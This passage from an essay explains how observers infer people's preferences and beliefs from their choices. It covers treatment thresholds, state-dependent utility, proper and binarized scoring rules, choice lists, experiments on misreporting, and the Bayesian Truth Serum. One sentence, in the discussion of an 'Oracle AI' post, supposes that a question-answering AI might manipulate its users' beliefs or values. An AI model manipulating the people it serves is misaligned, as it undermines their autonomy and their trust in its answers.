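| 0.5 | Equally bad |
| 0.8 | A quarter as bad |

The doctor in the last row would far rather miss a heart attack than treat someone needlessly. She behaves exactly like the doctor in the first row.

Laidlaw and Russell deal with this by assuming that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities, though they admit that observers rarely do. The assumption matters a good deal for one of their proposed uses, checking for discrimination. If a doctor's estimated cost ratio is lower for uninsured patients than for insured ones, she may care less about missing their heart attacks. But she would show the same pattern if she cared equally about both groups and underestimated how often uninsured patients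 have heart attacks. These are different faults, and better information about heart attack rates might be enough to correct the second.

The observer could ask her for a probability before each decision. The observer then knows which row of the table she is in, provided she acts on the number she states. She might not, for example if she decides to treat and then writes down a high probability to satisfy the hospital's lawyers.

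We can also check her answers against her decisions. If the costs are the same for every patient, she should switch from sending patients home to treating them at a single reported probability. If she treats one patient at a reported 0.15 but sends another home at 0.4, something is wrong with her reports or the model of her decisions, or the costs differ between patients. Researchers have begun to estimate cost ratios for language models in a similar way.

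A report is also useful when the doctor ignores some of the evidence, because her stated probability already reflects whatever she looked at. In a hectic emergency room, she may go by blood pressure and heart rate and never look at the heart trace. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who knows this can work out the probability from those two readings and find the threshold as before. If the observer has no report and doesn't know which evidence she uses, the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and in some cases no number is enough.

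A sincere report also doesn't show how the doctor uses the number. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not follow expected utility, and mention prospect theory, a rival account of how people handle risk. Suppose the doctor sincerely reports 20% but gives it the weight of a 30% chance when she decides. Her switch at 0.2 then reflects a cost ratio of 7 to 3, not 4 to 1. To correct for this, the observer would also have to measure how she weights probabilities.

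An agent's choice also depends on the options it has. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for doctors who can order another test, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Both depend partly on how reliable and how risky the test is. A doctor who orders a scan at p = 0.2 may therefore have the same priorities as a colleague with no scanner who starts treatment at the same p.

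Misunderstanding what p refers to can do as much damage as getting its value wrong. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. Anticoagulants lower that risk but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose 5% of these patients would have another clot without treatment, and the drug prevents 80% of clots but causes a serious bleed in 4% of patients. Treating 100 patients then prevents four clots and causes four bleeds. A doctor who is indifferent between treating and not treating them must therefore think a bleed is as bad as a clot.

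But the new clot is both the disease and the harm that treatment is meant to prevent. A careless analyst may enter the 5% twice, once as the probability of disease and once as the harm it does. This reduces the calculated benefit of treatment to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.002 and makes the doctor seem to consider a bleed only a twentieth as bad as a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by taking the patient's predisposition to clots as certain and asking how high the risk of a new one must be to justify treatment. Asking the doctor for a probability would have prevented the mistake only if the question made clear which event it was about.

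### When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

Suppose Ines, a farmer, is indifferent between getting $100 if there is a drought and getting $100 if there isn't. Her indifference has at least two explanations. She may think a drought is as likely as not and value the money equally either way, or she may think a drought is less likely but need money much more when her crops fail. In the second case her utility is state-dependent, meaning that how much she values money depends on the state of the world.

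| Explanation | Credence × value of $100 in a drought | Credence × value of $100 otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the two equally likely, and money is worth the same in both | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| She thinks a drought unlikely, but money is worth four times as much in one | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed this problem in 1990. Choices depend only on the products, and the products are the same in both rows. Offering Ines more bets won't help, because there is a general recipe for constructing rival explanations. Take any credences P and utilities U that fit her choices. Replace P with different credences Q that rule out the same states, and multiply all the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s). Then

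Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × U = P(s) × U,

so every act keeps exactly the expected utility it had before.

Savage got a single answer by assuming that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Anscombe and Aumann assumed the same. Their conditions on preferences exclude some agents, such as someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun. But Ines prefers more money to less whatever the weather, so she can satisfy every condition and still value money four times as much in a drought. Her credences are unique only if we choose to describe her with utilities that don't vary between states.

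It isn't even obvious what counts as the same prize. Suppose that a foreign coin, the crown, will be worth $1 if there is a drought and $4 if there isn't. Ines is indifferent between a dollar in one state and a dollar in the other, so she must value a crown without a drought four times as highly as a crown with one. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value will conclude that her credence in a drought is 0.5. An observer who assumes the same of crowns will conclude that it is 0.2. (This works for sums small enough that each extra dollar matters about as much as the last.)

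An independent report of credence is most useful here, because no amount of betting data can show how much more money matters to Ines in a drought. If she reports a credence of 0.2 in a drought, the observer can divide the products by her credences, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and learn that money matters four times as much to her in a drought as it does otherwise.

The report does have to be independent of the bets. Suppose someone pays Ines in dollars under a proper scoring rule to encourage her to answer carefully. A dollar is worth more to her in a drought, so the answer that maximises her expected utility is 0.5, although her credence is 0.2. Her answer then gives the observer no information beyond what her bets already provide. Asking her without payment avoids that problem, but the observer has to trust that she will answer honestly and has some idea of her own credence.

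### Separating goals from errors

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses sensibly, or at least in some known way, given what it believes and wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption.

An agent can be modelled as a reward function, which scores what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and confusion. Even if an observer knew what the agent would do in every possible situation, every reward function would be compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who gambles away their savings may want to be rich and be bad at pursuing that goal, or want to be poor and be good at it. This follows because any reward function can be paired with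 a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what reward function it receives.

Many inference problems look this hopeless until one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and found that absurd explanations do very well:

- The agent wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
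- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does at every moment, and always fails.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible.

A sensible explanation of an agent's behavior also has an opposite that is about equally simple. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but is perfectly incompetent at losing. Turning a program that models the first player into one that models the second takes little more than two minus signs, one to reverse the goal and one to reverse how the player pursues it.

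Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't claim to prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would have to classify this effect as an error, specify its size for each product, and classify people's willingness to pay more for nicer chocolate as a taste. Behaviour alone doesn't show which is an error and which is a taste, and people from different cultures classify them differently.

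This part of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one available. If human behaviour comes from wants and a biased planner, then describing both might be the most compact way to generate it, and the absurd explanations would be slightly longer. A similar argument could be made against using simplicity in physics, since one could always say that the universe began as nothing and that its only law is a list of everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

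The pair of chess players is harder to dismiss. We don't need to choose between two descriptions of the universe that predict the same events, but anyone advising a chess player needs to know what she wants. An assistant who thinks she wants to lose will give her the opposite advice from one who thinks she wants to win, and nothing she has ever done on a chessboard can show which of them is right.

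Despite this, people manage to work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which the paper calls normative assumptions, and that these can't come from observation alone. Revealed preference, the economist's practice of inferring wants from choices, relies on a strong normative assumption, that people are rational.

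An agent's report of its credences can prevent some mistakes about its goals, because the planner includes the agent's false beliefs. In the penicillin case, for example, the intern could have asked the doctor whether she thought the patient was allergic. For the same reason, researchers have proposed that AI systems model what their human evaluators believe.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, knowing how likely Alice thinks she is to win seems enough to explain what she wants from her choice. Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls, and the hand ends. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may love Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose.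 Her call is sensible in both cases, even though her goals are opposite.

Alice wanted the money if she put her chance of winning at 90%, and wanted Bob to win if she put it at 10%. This inference works only because the example stipulates that she pursues her goal rationally, given her estimate. Without that stipulation, an Alice who was 90% sure of winning might have wanted Bob to win and blundered. Her credence rules out explanations that depend on a false belief, but not those in which she acts badly on a true one.

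Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside Alice's decision process to see which estimate she used and how. They point out that this requires knowing what each part of the process represents. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and neurons have no labels.

The short post *Oracle AI* gives another reason to expect the separation to be difficult. If programmers could define the difference between human beliefs and human values, they could instruct a question-answering AI to make people's beliefs more accurate while leaving their values almost unchanged. That would block some of the ways the AI might manipulate its users. According to the post, the fact that such a definition would be so useful is a reason to suspect that it won't be easy to find.

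Alice's report is also behaviour. She chooses to say "90%", so the same reasoning that can explain her call as a blunder can explain her report as a bluff. Using the report as independent evidence of what she believes requires assuming that she is honest and knows what she believes. Inferring what she wants also requires assuming that she acts sensibly on that belief.

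## How can people be rewarded for reporting their true confidence?

Paying people for accuracy is meant to get them to report their credences honestly and carefully, but the wrong payment can make honest people exaggerate.

Suppose an editor asks Omar, a reporter from another town, how likely the council is to build the road past the two neighbours' houses. Omar's credence is 0.7, and he doesn't mind what the council decides. The editor promises him $100 times the probability he gives to whatever happens. If he reports q, he expects to earn

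0.7 × $100q + 0.3 × $100(1 − q) = $30 + $40q.

That is largest when q = 1, so Omar does best by claiming to be certain. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that this "linear" rule leads everyone with a credence above 0.5 to report 1 and everyone with a credence below 0.5 to report 0.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to exaggerate. Let S(q, 1) be the payment if the event happens and S(q, 0) the payment if it doesn't. A person with credence p who reports q expects

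p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is strictly proper if, whatever p is, this sum is largest at q = p and smaller for every other report.

The most popular example is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared distance between that number and the report. Omar's penalty is therefore (1 − q)² if the council builds the road and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

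p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on the report, and it is zero only when q = p. So the quadratic rule is strictly proper.

With a credence of 0.7, Omar minimizes his expected penalty by reporting 0.7, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 1 adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.30. Reporting 0.6 adds only 0.01, so being slightly dishonest barely increases his expected penalty.

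The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected penalty is smallest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means q = p. The two rules differ most for people who are nearly certain and turn out to be wrong.

| Reported probability of the road | Quadratic penalty if there is no road | Logarithmic penalty if there is no road |
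|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

When a forecast is wrong, the quadratic rule penalizes a report of 0.999 hardly any more than one of 0.99, while the logarithmic rule adds about 2.3 to the penalty for each extra nine. That makes the logarithmic rule attractive for rare disasters, where a chance of one in a hundred is very different from one in a thousand. But a single mistaken report of 1 receives an infinite penalty, which would outweigh any number of good forecasts and which no experimenter could enforce as a fine.

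There are infinitely many other proper rules, and Healy explains a theorem by Leonard Savage and Mark Schervish that describes them all. For any given report, a graph of the expected payment against the person's credence is a straight line. Someone who wants the highest expected payment chooses the report whose line is highest at their own credence. The rule is proper exactly when there is a curve that bends upwards and each report's line is tangent to it at the reported credence. Every such curve gives a proper rule.

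### People who dislike risk

A proper rule rewards honesty from people who want to maximise their expected earnings, but most people also care about risk. Suppose the editor pays Omar $100 minus $100 times his quadratic penalty. If he reports his true confidence of 0.7, he gets $91 with the road and $51 without it, for an average of $79. If he reports 0.5, he gets $75 either way, which a cautious person might prefer.

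How far Omar moves his report depends on how cautious he is. If he values money by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to him as $25, his best report is about 0.65. The editor can't distinguish him from a colleague whose credence is 0.65 and who doesn't mind risk.

Smaller payments would help in theory, because people should care less about risk when little is at stake. In *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to elicit beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) point out that experiments find aversion to risk even at low stakes, and that small payments also give people less reason to be careful. Frank Ramsey worried in 1926 about people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". Another remedy is to have Omar also report on events with known chances. If he says 0.65 for an event he knows has a 70% chance, the editor can read his other 0.65s as 0.7s. This takes extra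 time, and the correction has errors of its own.

A neater solution is to pay in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, which appeared in a journal in 2013, developed a general version:

1. Omar reports q.
2. The council decides, and the editor works out his quadratic penalty.
3. A computer draws a number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely.
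4. Omar wins a fixed prize, say $8, if his penalty is below that number. Otherwise he gets nothing.

His chance of winning is 1 minus the penalty. If he reports 0.7, it is 91% with the road and 51% without it, or 0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% = 79% overall. Reporting 0.5 gives him 75%, and reporting 1 gives him 70%. Only two outcomes are possible, winning and not winning, so however he feels about risk, he should want the highest chance of winning. Hossain and Okui found that participants' reports were closer to the true probabilities under this binarized scoring rule than under the quadratic rule with cash. (The logarithmic rule doesn't fit this scheme, because nobody can turn an infinite penalty into a chance of winning.)

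In 2009, the economist Edi Karni described a different method, often called the matching mechanism. Omar again reports a number, and a computer again draws one at random. If the draw is below his report, he gets a bet that pays $8 if the council builds the road. If it is above, he gets a lottery ticket that pays $8 with a chance equal to the draw.

Misreporting can only hurt him. Suppose he thinks the bet has a 70% chance of paying. If he reports 0.9 and the computer draws 0.8, he gets the bet when he could have had an 80% lottery ticket. If he reports 0.5 and the computer draws 0.6, he gets a 60% ticket when he could have had the bet. In *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) treat paying in chances as a general principle for getting honest opinions from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown.

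### Choice lists

The matching mechanism is easier to follow as a list of choices. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends a table with two options in each row. For Omar, Option A is always "$8 if the council builds the road". Option B is "$8 with a 1% chance" in row 1, a 2% chance in row 2, and so on up to 100%. He chooses one option in each row, and the experimenter picks a row at random and pays him according to his choice in that row. Omar should take A until about row 70 and B after that. Instead of ticking a hundred boxes, he can type in "70" and let the computer fill in the table.

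This is the comparison with a numbered wheel that revealed Nora's credence in snow, with a payment attached.

Choice lists require weaker assumptions than the binarized rule does. To see that 0.7 is his best report under the binarized rule, Omar has to combine his own credence with the stated chances of winning, as in the sum that came to 79%. People who don't combine the two kinds of probability this way may have no reason to be honest. With a list, he only has to decide which of two options he prefers in each row. Lying would give him an option he likes less in some rows and would never give him one he likes more. Healy points out in *Explaining the BDM* that people don't even have to follow expected utility theory, as long as they never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another.

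*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* reaches a similar conclusion about a wide range of methods. Under broad conditions, binary-choice lists can elicit the same information as scoring rules with the same or weaker assumptions. For several known lists, no method can elicit that information with weaker assumptions.

Lists still have drawbacks. Someone who prefers known odds to unknown ones will switch to the lottery too early. Lists also reward precision even less than the binarized rule does. If Omar reports 0.6 instead of 0.7, his chance of winning drops only when the computer picks one of about ten rows, and then by five percentage points on average. Overall, his chance falls by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

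How a mechanism is presented also affects the accuracy of reports. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, compared two versions of Karni's mechanism. In one, participants declared a number. In the other, a clock rose as in an auction, and participants decided when to drop out. When enough participants were naive, the clock version gave more accurate beliefs, both because people found the best strategy more often and because the clock sometimes stopped before a naive participant had given an answer.

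### People with a stake in the answer

Paying in chances removes the effect of risk aversion, but it doesn't help with people like Ines the farmer, for whom a prize is worth more when times are bad. The café owner has the same credence in the road as Omar, but her business will struggle without it. Suppose an extra $8 is worth twice as much to her if the council cancels the road. Offer her the choice list, and count $8 with the road as 1 unit of utility:

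- Option A, the bet on the road, is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.
- Option B, a lottery ticket with chance r, is worth r × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) = 1.3r.

She switches at r = 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Her best report is also 0.54 under both the binarized rule and the quadratic rule with small cash payments.

Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability of an event from someone with a stake in it unless the experimenter knows that person's full utility function. Hossain and Okui think this is rarely a problem in a laboratory, where participants have no stake in which ball is drawn from an urn. It is a bigger problem outside the laboratory, because the people who know most about a decision are often those it will affect.

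Experimenters can also accidentally give people a stake in the event they are predicting. Suppose a player earns $10 if her partner cooperates and is also paid for predicting what the partner will do. By leaning her prediction towards betrayal, she can ensure that she earns something either way. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich in which the more people had bet on an event, the more biased their reported probabilities for it were. Other studies found no sign of hedging, though their evidence was mostly indirect. A common precaution is to pay for either the choice or the prediction, picked at random, so that people can't use one to offset a loss on the other.

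### Questions that change the choice

Random payment doesn't solve the problem when a question is about the participant's own choice. Suppose Lena is taking a multiple-choice test. On one question, she thinks answer A has a 40% chance of being right and B and C have 30% each, and she is certain D is wrong. A right answer earns $5. The examiner then asks how likely her answer is to be right and pays $10 minus $10 times the quadratic penalty.

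- If she picks A and honestly reports 0.4, she expects 0.4 × $5 + $10 × (1 − 0.24) = $9.60.
- If she picks D and honestly reports 0, she gets $10 for certain.

So Lena should choose the answer she knows is wrong. Her report would be honest, but her choice would no longer show which answer she thinks is right. Paying for only one of the two parts, chosen at random, would halve both amounts, so D would still pay more.

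In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) worked out which questions experimenters can reward without this side effect. Lena's question is one of them if the examiner uses the matching mechanism. If she reports honestly and her answer has a chance p of being right, she wins the prize with probability (1 + p²)/2. That is 58% for answer A and 50% for D, so both payments now favour her best answer.

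Some questions are safe whatever the task. Let a be the person's choice, θ the state of the world, u(a, θ) what the choice earns and X(a, θ) the quantity in the question. The basic safe form is

X(a, θ) = u(a, θ) + d(θ),

where d(θ) is anything the choice can't affect. An experimenter can also rescale such a question, even differently for each choice. Asking people how much they expect to earn fits the formula, and so does asking how much they would pay to swap their choice for whichever turns out best. "How likely is it that you made the best choice?" generally doesn't fit, although it sounds like the natural way to ask about confidence.

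Rewarding people for judging how likely they are to reach a cutoff score causes particular trouble, because they can change their answers to make that judgment easier. Suppose two true-or-false questions depend on the same fact, and Lena is 60% sure that both statements are true and 40% sure that both are false. To get the most right answers on average, she should mark both "true". But if the examiner also rewards her for judging how likely she is to get at least one right, she can mark one "true" and the other "false". This guarantees exactly one right answer, so she can report 100% and collect the full reward for that judgment.

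Higher pay for right answers would discourage this when she is 60% sure, but not when she is almost undecided. If she were 51% sure, and the belief question paid up to $10 under the quadratic rule, each right answer would have to earn about $125 to keep her from mixing her answers. In *Non-distortionary belief elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2024) give the example of students who have taken a test in microeconomics and macroeconomics. An examiner can safely reward them for estimating their total score, or how much better they did in one part than in the other, but not their chance of getting at least half the questions right. Pęski and Stewart prove that, under mild conditions, no payment scheme makes a single question about a cutoff like this safe on a test with several questions.

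The proof applies when the examiner asks for only one number. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*, avoid the problem by asking about every choice the person could have made. Under their Counterfactual Scoring Rule, Lena would report her chance of getting at least one right answer for each of the four ways of filling in the test:

- 60% if she marks both "true";
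- 100% if she marks the first "true" and the second "false";
- 100% if she marks the first "false" and the second "true";
- 40% if she marks both "false".

She wins a fixed prize with a chance that rises with

u(a, θ) − Σ [Y(aⱼ, θ) − rⱼ]².

Here Y(aⱼ, θ) is 1 if answer pattern aⱼ would get at least one question right and 0 if not, and rⱼ is her report for that pattern. The sum covers all four patterns, so it is the same whichever she picks. Her choice affects only u, so she does best by answering the test as well as she can.

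The number of questions the experimenter must ask grows with the number of choices. Four choices are manageable, but a test with 20 questions and four possible answers to each can be filled in over a trillion ways. Chen and colleagues suggest shortcuts, such as asking for the person's whole set of credences when there are few possible states, or grouping similar choices together. The experimenter must also be able to learn what would have happened under the choices the person didn't make. An examiner with an answer key can do this, but a hospital usually can't tell how a patient would have done without the treatment.

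Rewarding people for accurate guesses can give them a reason to change the outcome they are guessing about. In a well-known experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund (2007), participants did sums and chose between a fixed payment for each right answer and a tournament that only the best of four would win. They also earned a bonus for guessing their own rank. Pęski and Stewart point out that people who didn't expect to win the tournament could gain by doing badly on purpose and guessing that they had come last. Chen and colleagues would ask each participant how likely they were to earn at least a certain amount under each payment scheme.

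### When people see the incentives

All these methods assume that people can tell, or at least believe, that honesty is in their interest. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this assumption for the binarized rule by asking people a question and giving them the answer.

Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen. The computer picked one at random, and the screen showed the chance that it was red, such as 8 in 10. The students then had to report the chance that the urn was red. Anyone who understood the task and wanted the $8 prize should have repeated the number on the screen. The students were in groups of about 60. Every group heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning, but the groups differed in what else they learned about the payments.

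| What students learned besides "accuracy pays best" | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the procedure, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The description and the exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Explaining the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Participants in another group started without these details, but after each round they learned what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two of ten rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

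Among students who knew the exact chances, 54% of the false reports about uneven urns lay between the true number and one half, and 33% lay between the true number and the nearer end of the scale. The payments may explain why false reports more often leaned toward one half. When the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. The student loses 5 percentage points in the likely case and gains 15 in the unlikely one, and the overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%, a difference worth about eight cents. One student said they stuck to 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whether the urn was red or blue.

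Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the misreporting, since students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who did it. Trouble with the arithmetic explains some of it, because the calculator helped. But when Danz and colleagues offered the same gambles to 162 other people without asking for their beliefs, most didn't choose the gamble with the best overall chance of winning. Many people apparently prefer a decent chance of winning in both cases, even if their overall chance is slightly lower.

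A different formula probably wouldn't help much. Healy shows that every proper rule has the same trade-off. For someone with a credence of 0.8, reporting slightly less gains four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it loses if it does. Among rules that pay in chances of a prize, the quadratic one already gives the strongest guaranteed incentive against small misreports. A choice list makes the trade-off less visible by splitting it into separate rows. But Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the matching mechanism, because participants misunderstood them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

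Such errors can make a difference in beliefs look like a difference in preferences. Danz and colleagues repeated the tournament experiment with the binarized rule. Among participants who didn't see the exact incentives, women rated their chance of winning about 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. Women were 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, and adjusting for reported confidence reduced this gap to 15 points. Among participants who saw the incentives, the gap in reported confidence was only 4 points and could easily have been chance. Adjusting for confidence no longer reduced the gap in entry, which went from 36 points to 38. A researcher who had only the second group's reports would have concluded that women were just as confident as men but liked competition less. The groups had only 74 and 68 people, but reports that drift towards the middle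 would produce this pattern.

Researchers could tell people, truthfully, that accuracy pays best, and give the details only on request. Only one of the 60 students in the group without details asked for them. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution because the incentives are supposed to encourage honesty, yet here they work best when people don't see the details. The urn experiment also had no unpaid group, so it can't show whether the prize helped.

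### Paying or simply asking

Charness and colleagues reviewed comparisons between paid and unpaid reports and found that asking people without paying them does about as well as using complicated payment schemes. Unpaid respondents may not bother to think and may fall back on 0%, 50% or 100%. They may also choose a number that makes them look good or justifies something they have done. But people seem to make equally serious errors under complicated payment schemes.

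Later online experiments also found that rewards for accuracy do not always improve it. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and the matching mechanism. When participants reported probabilities that the experimenters had given them, average accuracy was the same under all three. The flat fee took the least time, and the matching mechanism was the hardest to understand. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that both the binarized rule and the matching mechanism led to larger errors than unpaid questions, and that the increase was greater under the binarized rule. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under the matching mechanism but not under the binarized rule.

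These experiments are a fair test of whether payment makes cooperative people more accurate. They are much weaker evidence about people with a reason to lie, such as the doctor who writes down a high probability to satisfy the hospital's lawyers, because the only motive to misstate the chance of a red urn is to win the prize.

Simple payments may be better than either approach. Charness and colleagues favour asking, for example, how many of ten people will cooperate, and paying a fixed prize if the guess is exactly right. Participants need no formulas, and their attitudes to risk don't matter because there is only one prize. However, the answer gives the most likely number out of ten, which is slightly different from the probability that a single person will cooperate. Charness and colleagues expect such methods to work better than unpaid questions, but they found very few studies that had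 tested this.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. To learn whether a doctor's credence in an illness is above 0.2, an observer could offer her a choice between $10 if the patient is ill and a 20% chance of $10. This single row of a choice list may be enough to test a guess about her treatment threshold.

Someone who wants to infer preferences needs reports that are accurate and that match the beliefs people act on. Earlier laboratory studies suggest that paid reports predict people's own choices better than unpaid ones, even when the paid reports are no more accurate. Still, in several of the experiments that Charness and colleagues review, players chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs only 60% to 80% of the time. In the other cases, the player either misreported their belief or didn't act on it.

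## How can answers be rewarded when no fact will settle the question?

The editor could pay Omar for an accurate forecast because the council would eventually build the road or cancel it. Suppose the editor now wants to know whether residents think the plan is fair. Some may say "yes" to avoid a quarrel with the café owner, and others may tick a box without thinking. Paying for honest answers might help, but no later event will show which answers were honest.

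The same problem arises with most questions about opinions, tastes and private behaviour. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) points out that the right answer for each person is the one that matches what they privately think, and anyone who already knew what people thought wouldn't need a survey. Many questions about values are like this, such as how much privacy to give up for safety, or whether a chatbot's refusal was patronising. Some of them may have correct answers, but philosophers haven't agreed on them, and the editor can't wait until they do.

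The editor could ask what percentage of residents will call the plan fair and score the answer against the survey's results. But this elicits a forecast about other people, and the father could forecast perfectly without revealing his own opinion. Paying people for giving the most popular answer would be worse, because anyone who expected to be in the minority would earn more by lying.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

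In 2004, Dražen Prelec of MIT published a method that asks for both an opinion and a forecast. Each resident says whether the plan is fair and predicts what share of residents will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted).

Suppose 60% say "yes" and the average prediction was 45%. Everyone who said "yes" earns ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29, and everyone who said "no" earns ln(0.40/0.55), or about −0.32. "Yes" does well because it is more common than people predicted, and being the majority answer doesn't help it. If the average prediction had been 75%, the same 60% would have earned −0.22. (The exact formula uses a geometric average, which comes out slightly lower than an ordinary one when predictions differ.)

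The predictions earn a score too, so that people take them seriously. It is the sum, over the possible answers, of

actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share).

A perfect prediction scores 0, and any other prediction scores less. A prediction of 45% scores about −0.05. This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with the survey's own results as the outcome.

### Why honesty pays

It isn't obvious why rewarding surprisingly common answers should reward honest ones, especially for people with unpopular opinions. Suppose the café owner thinks the plan is fair and the father thinks it is unfair. Before forming an opinion, each would have thought it equally likely that 40% or 20% of residents consider the plan fair.

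The café owner can treat her own opinion as a poll of one person. Someone with her view is twice as easy to find if the share is 40% than if it is 20%, so her credence in 40% rises to 2/3, and she predicts that 33% will say "fair". The father disagrees with her, so his credence in 40% falls to 3/7, and he predicts 29%. If the café owner knows that people who disagree with her will predict about 29%, she expects the average prediction to be lower than her own. She therefore thinks the group is underestimating how many people share her opinion, even though she knows that most people don't.

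| Answer | Score if 40% think it fair | Score if 20% think it fair | What the café owner expects to earn | What the father expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fair" | 0.27 | −0.39 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| "Unfair" | −0.15 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 |

Each respondent expects to do better by being honest if everyone else is honest. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

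The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs (a common prior) and update them by Bayes' rule, so people who share an opinion make the same prediction. It also assumes so many respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the averages. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions. People who share an opinion make quite different predictions, and few people can say what they would have believed before they had an opinion.

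Honesty can still be rewarded when these assumptions are only roughly true, provided that people treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. There is plenty of evidence that they do. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect, but Robyn Dawes later argued that learning from a sample of one is rational. Because people generalize from their own opinions, their credences about other people's opinions also reveal a little about their own.

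The café owner might think, however, that she approves of the road only because she owns a café, in which case her opinion is little evidence of what the rest of the town thinks. The payments also give no incentive for honesty on questions where everyone already knows how opinion divides. If every resident had seen a reliable poll showing that 40% think the plan is fair, they would all predict 40%, and either answer would earn nothing, since ln(0.40/0.40) = ln(0.60/0.60) = 0.

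### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an older method, designed for people who rate products or vendors. The organiser converts each person's answer into a forecast of what another person will say, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, so people don't have to make predictions themselves.

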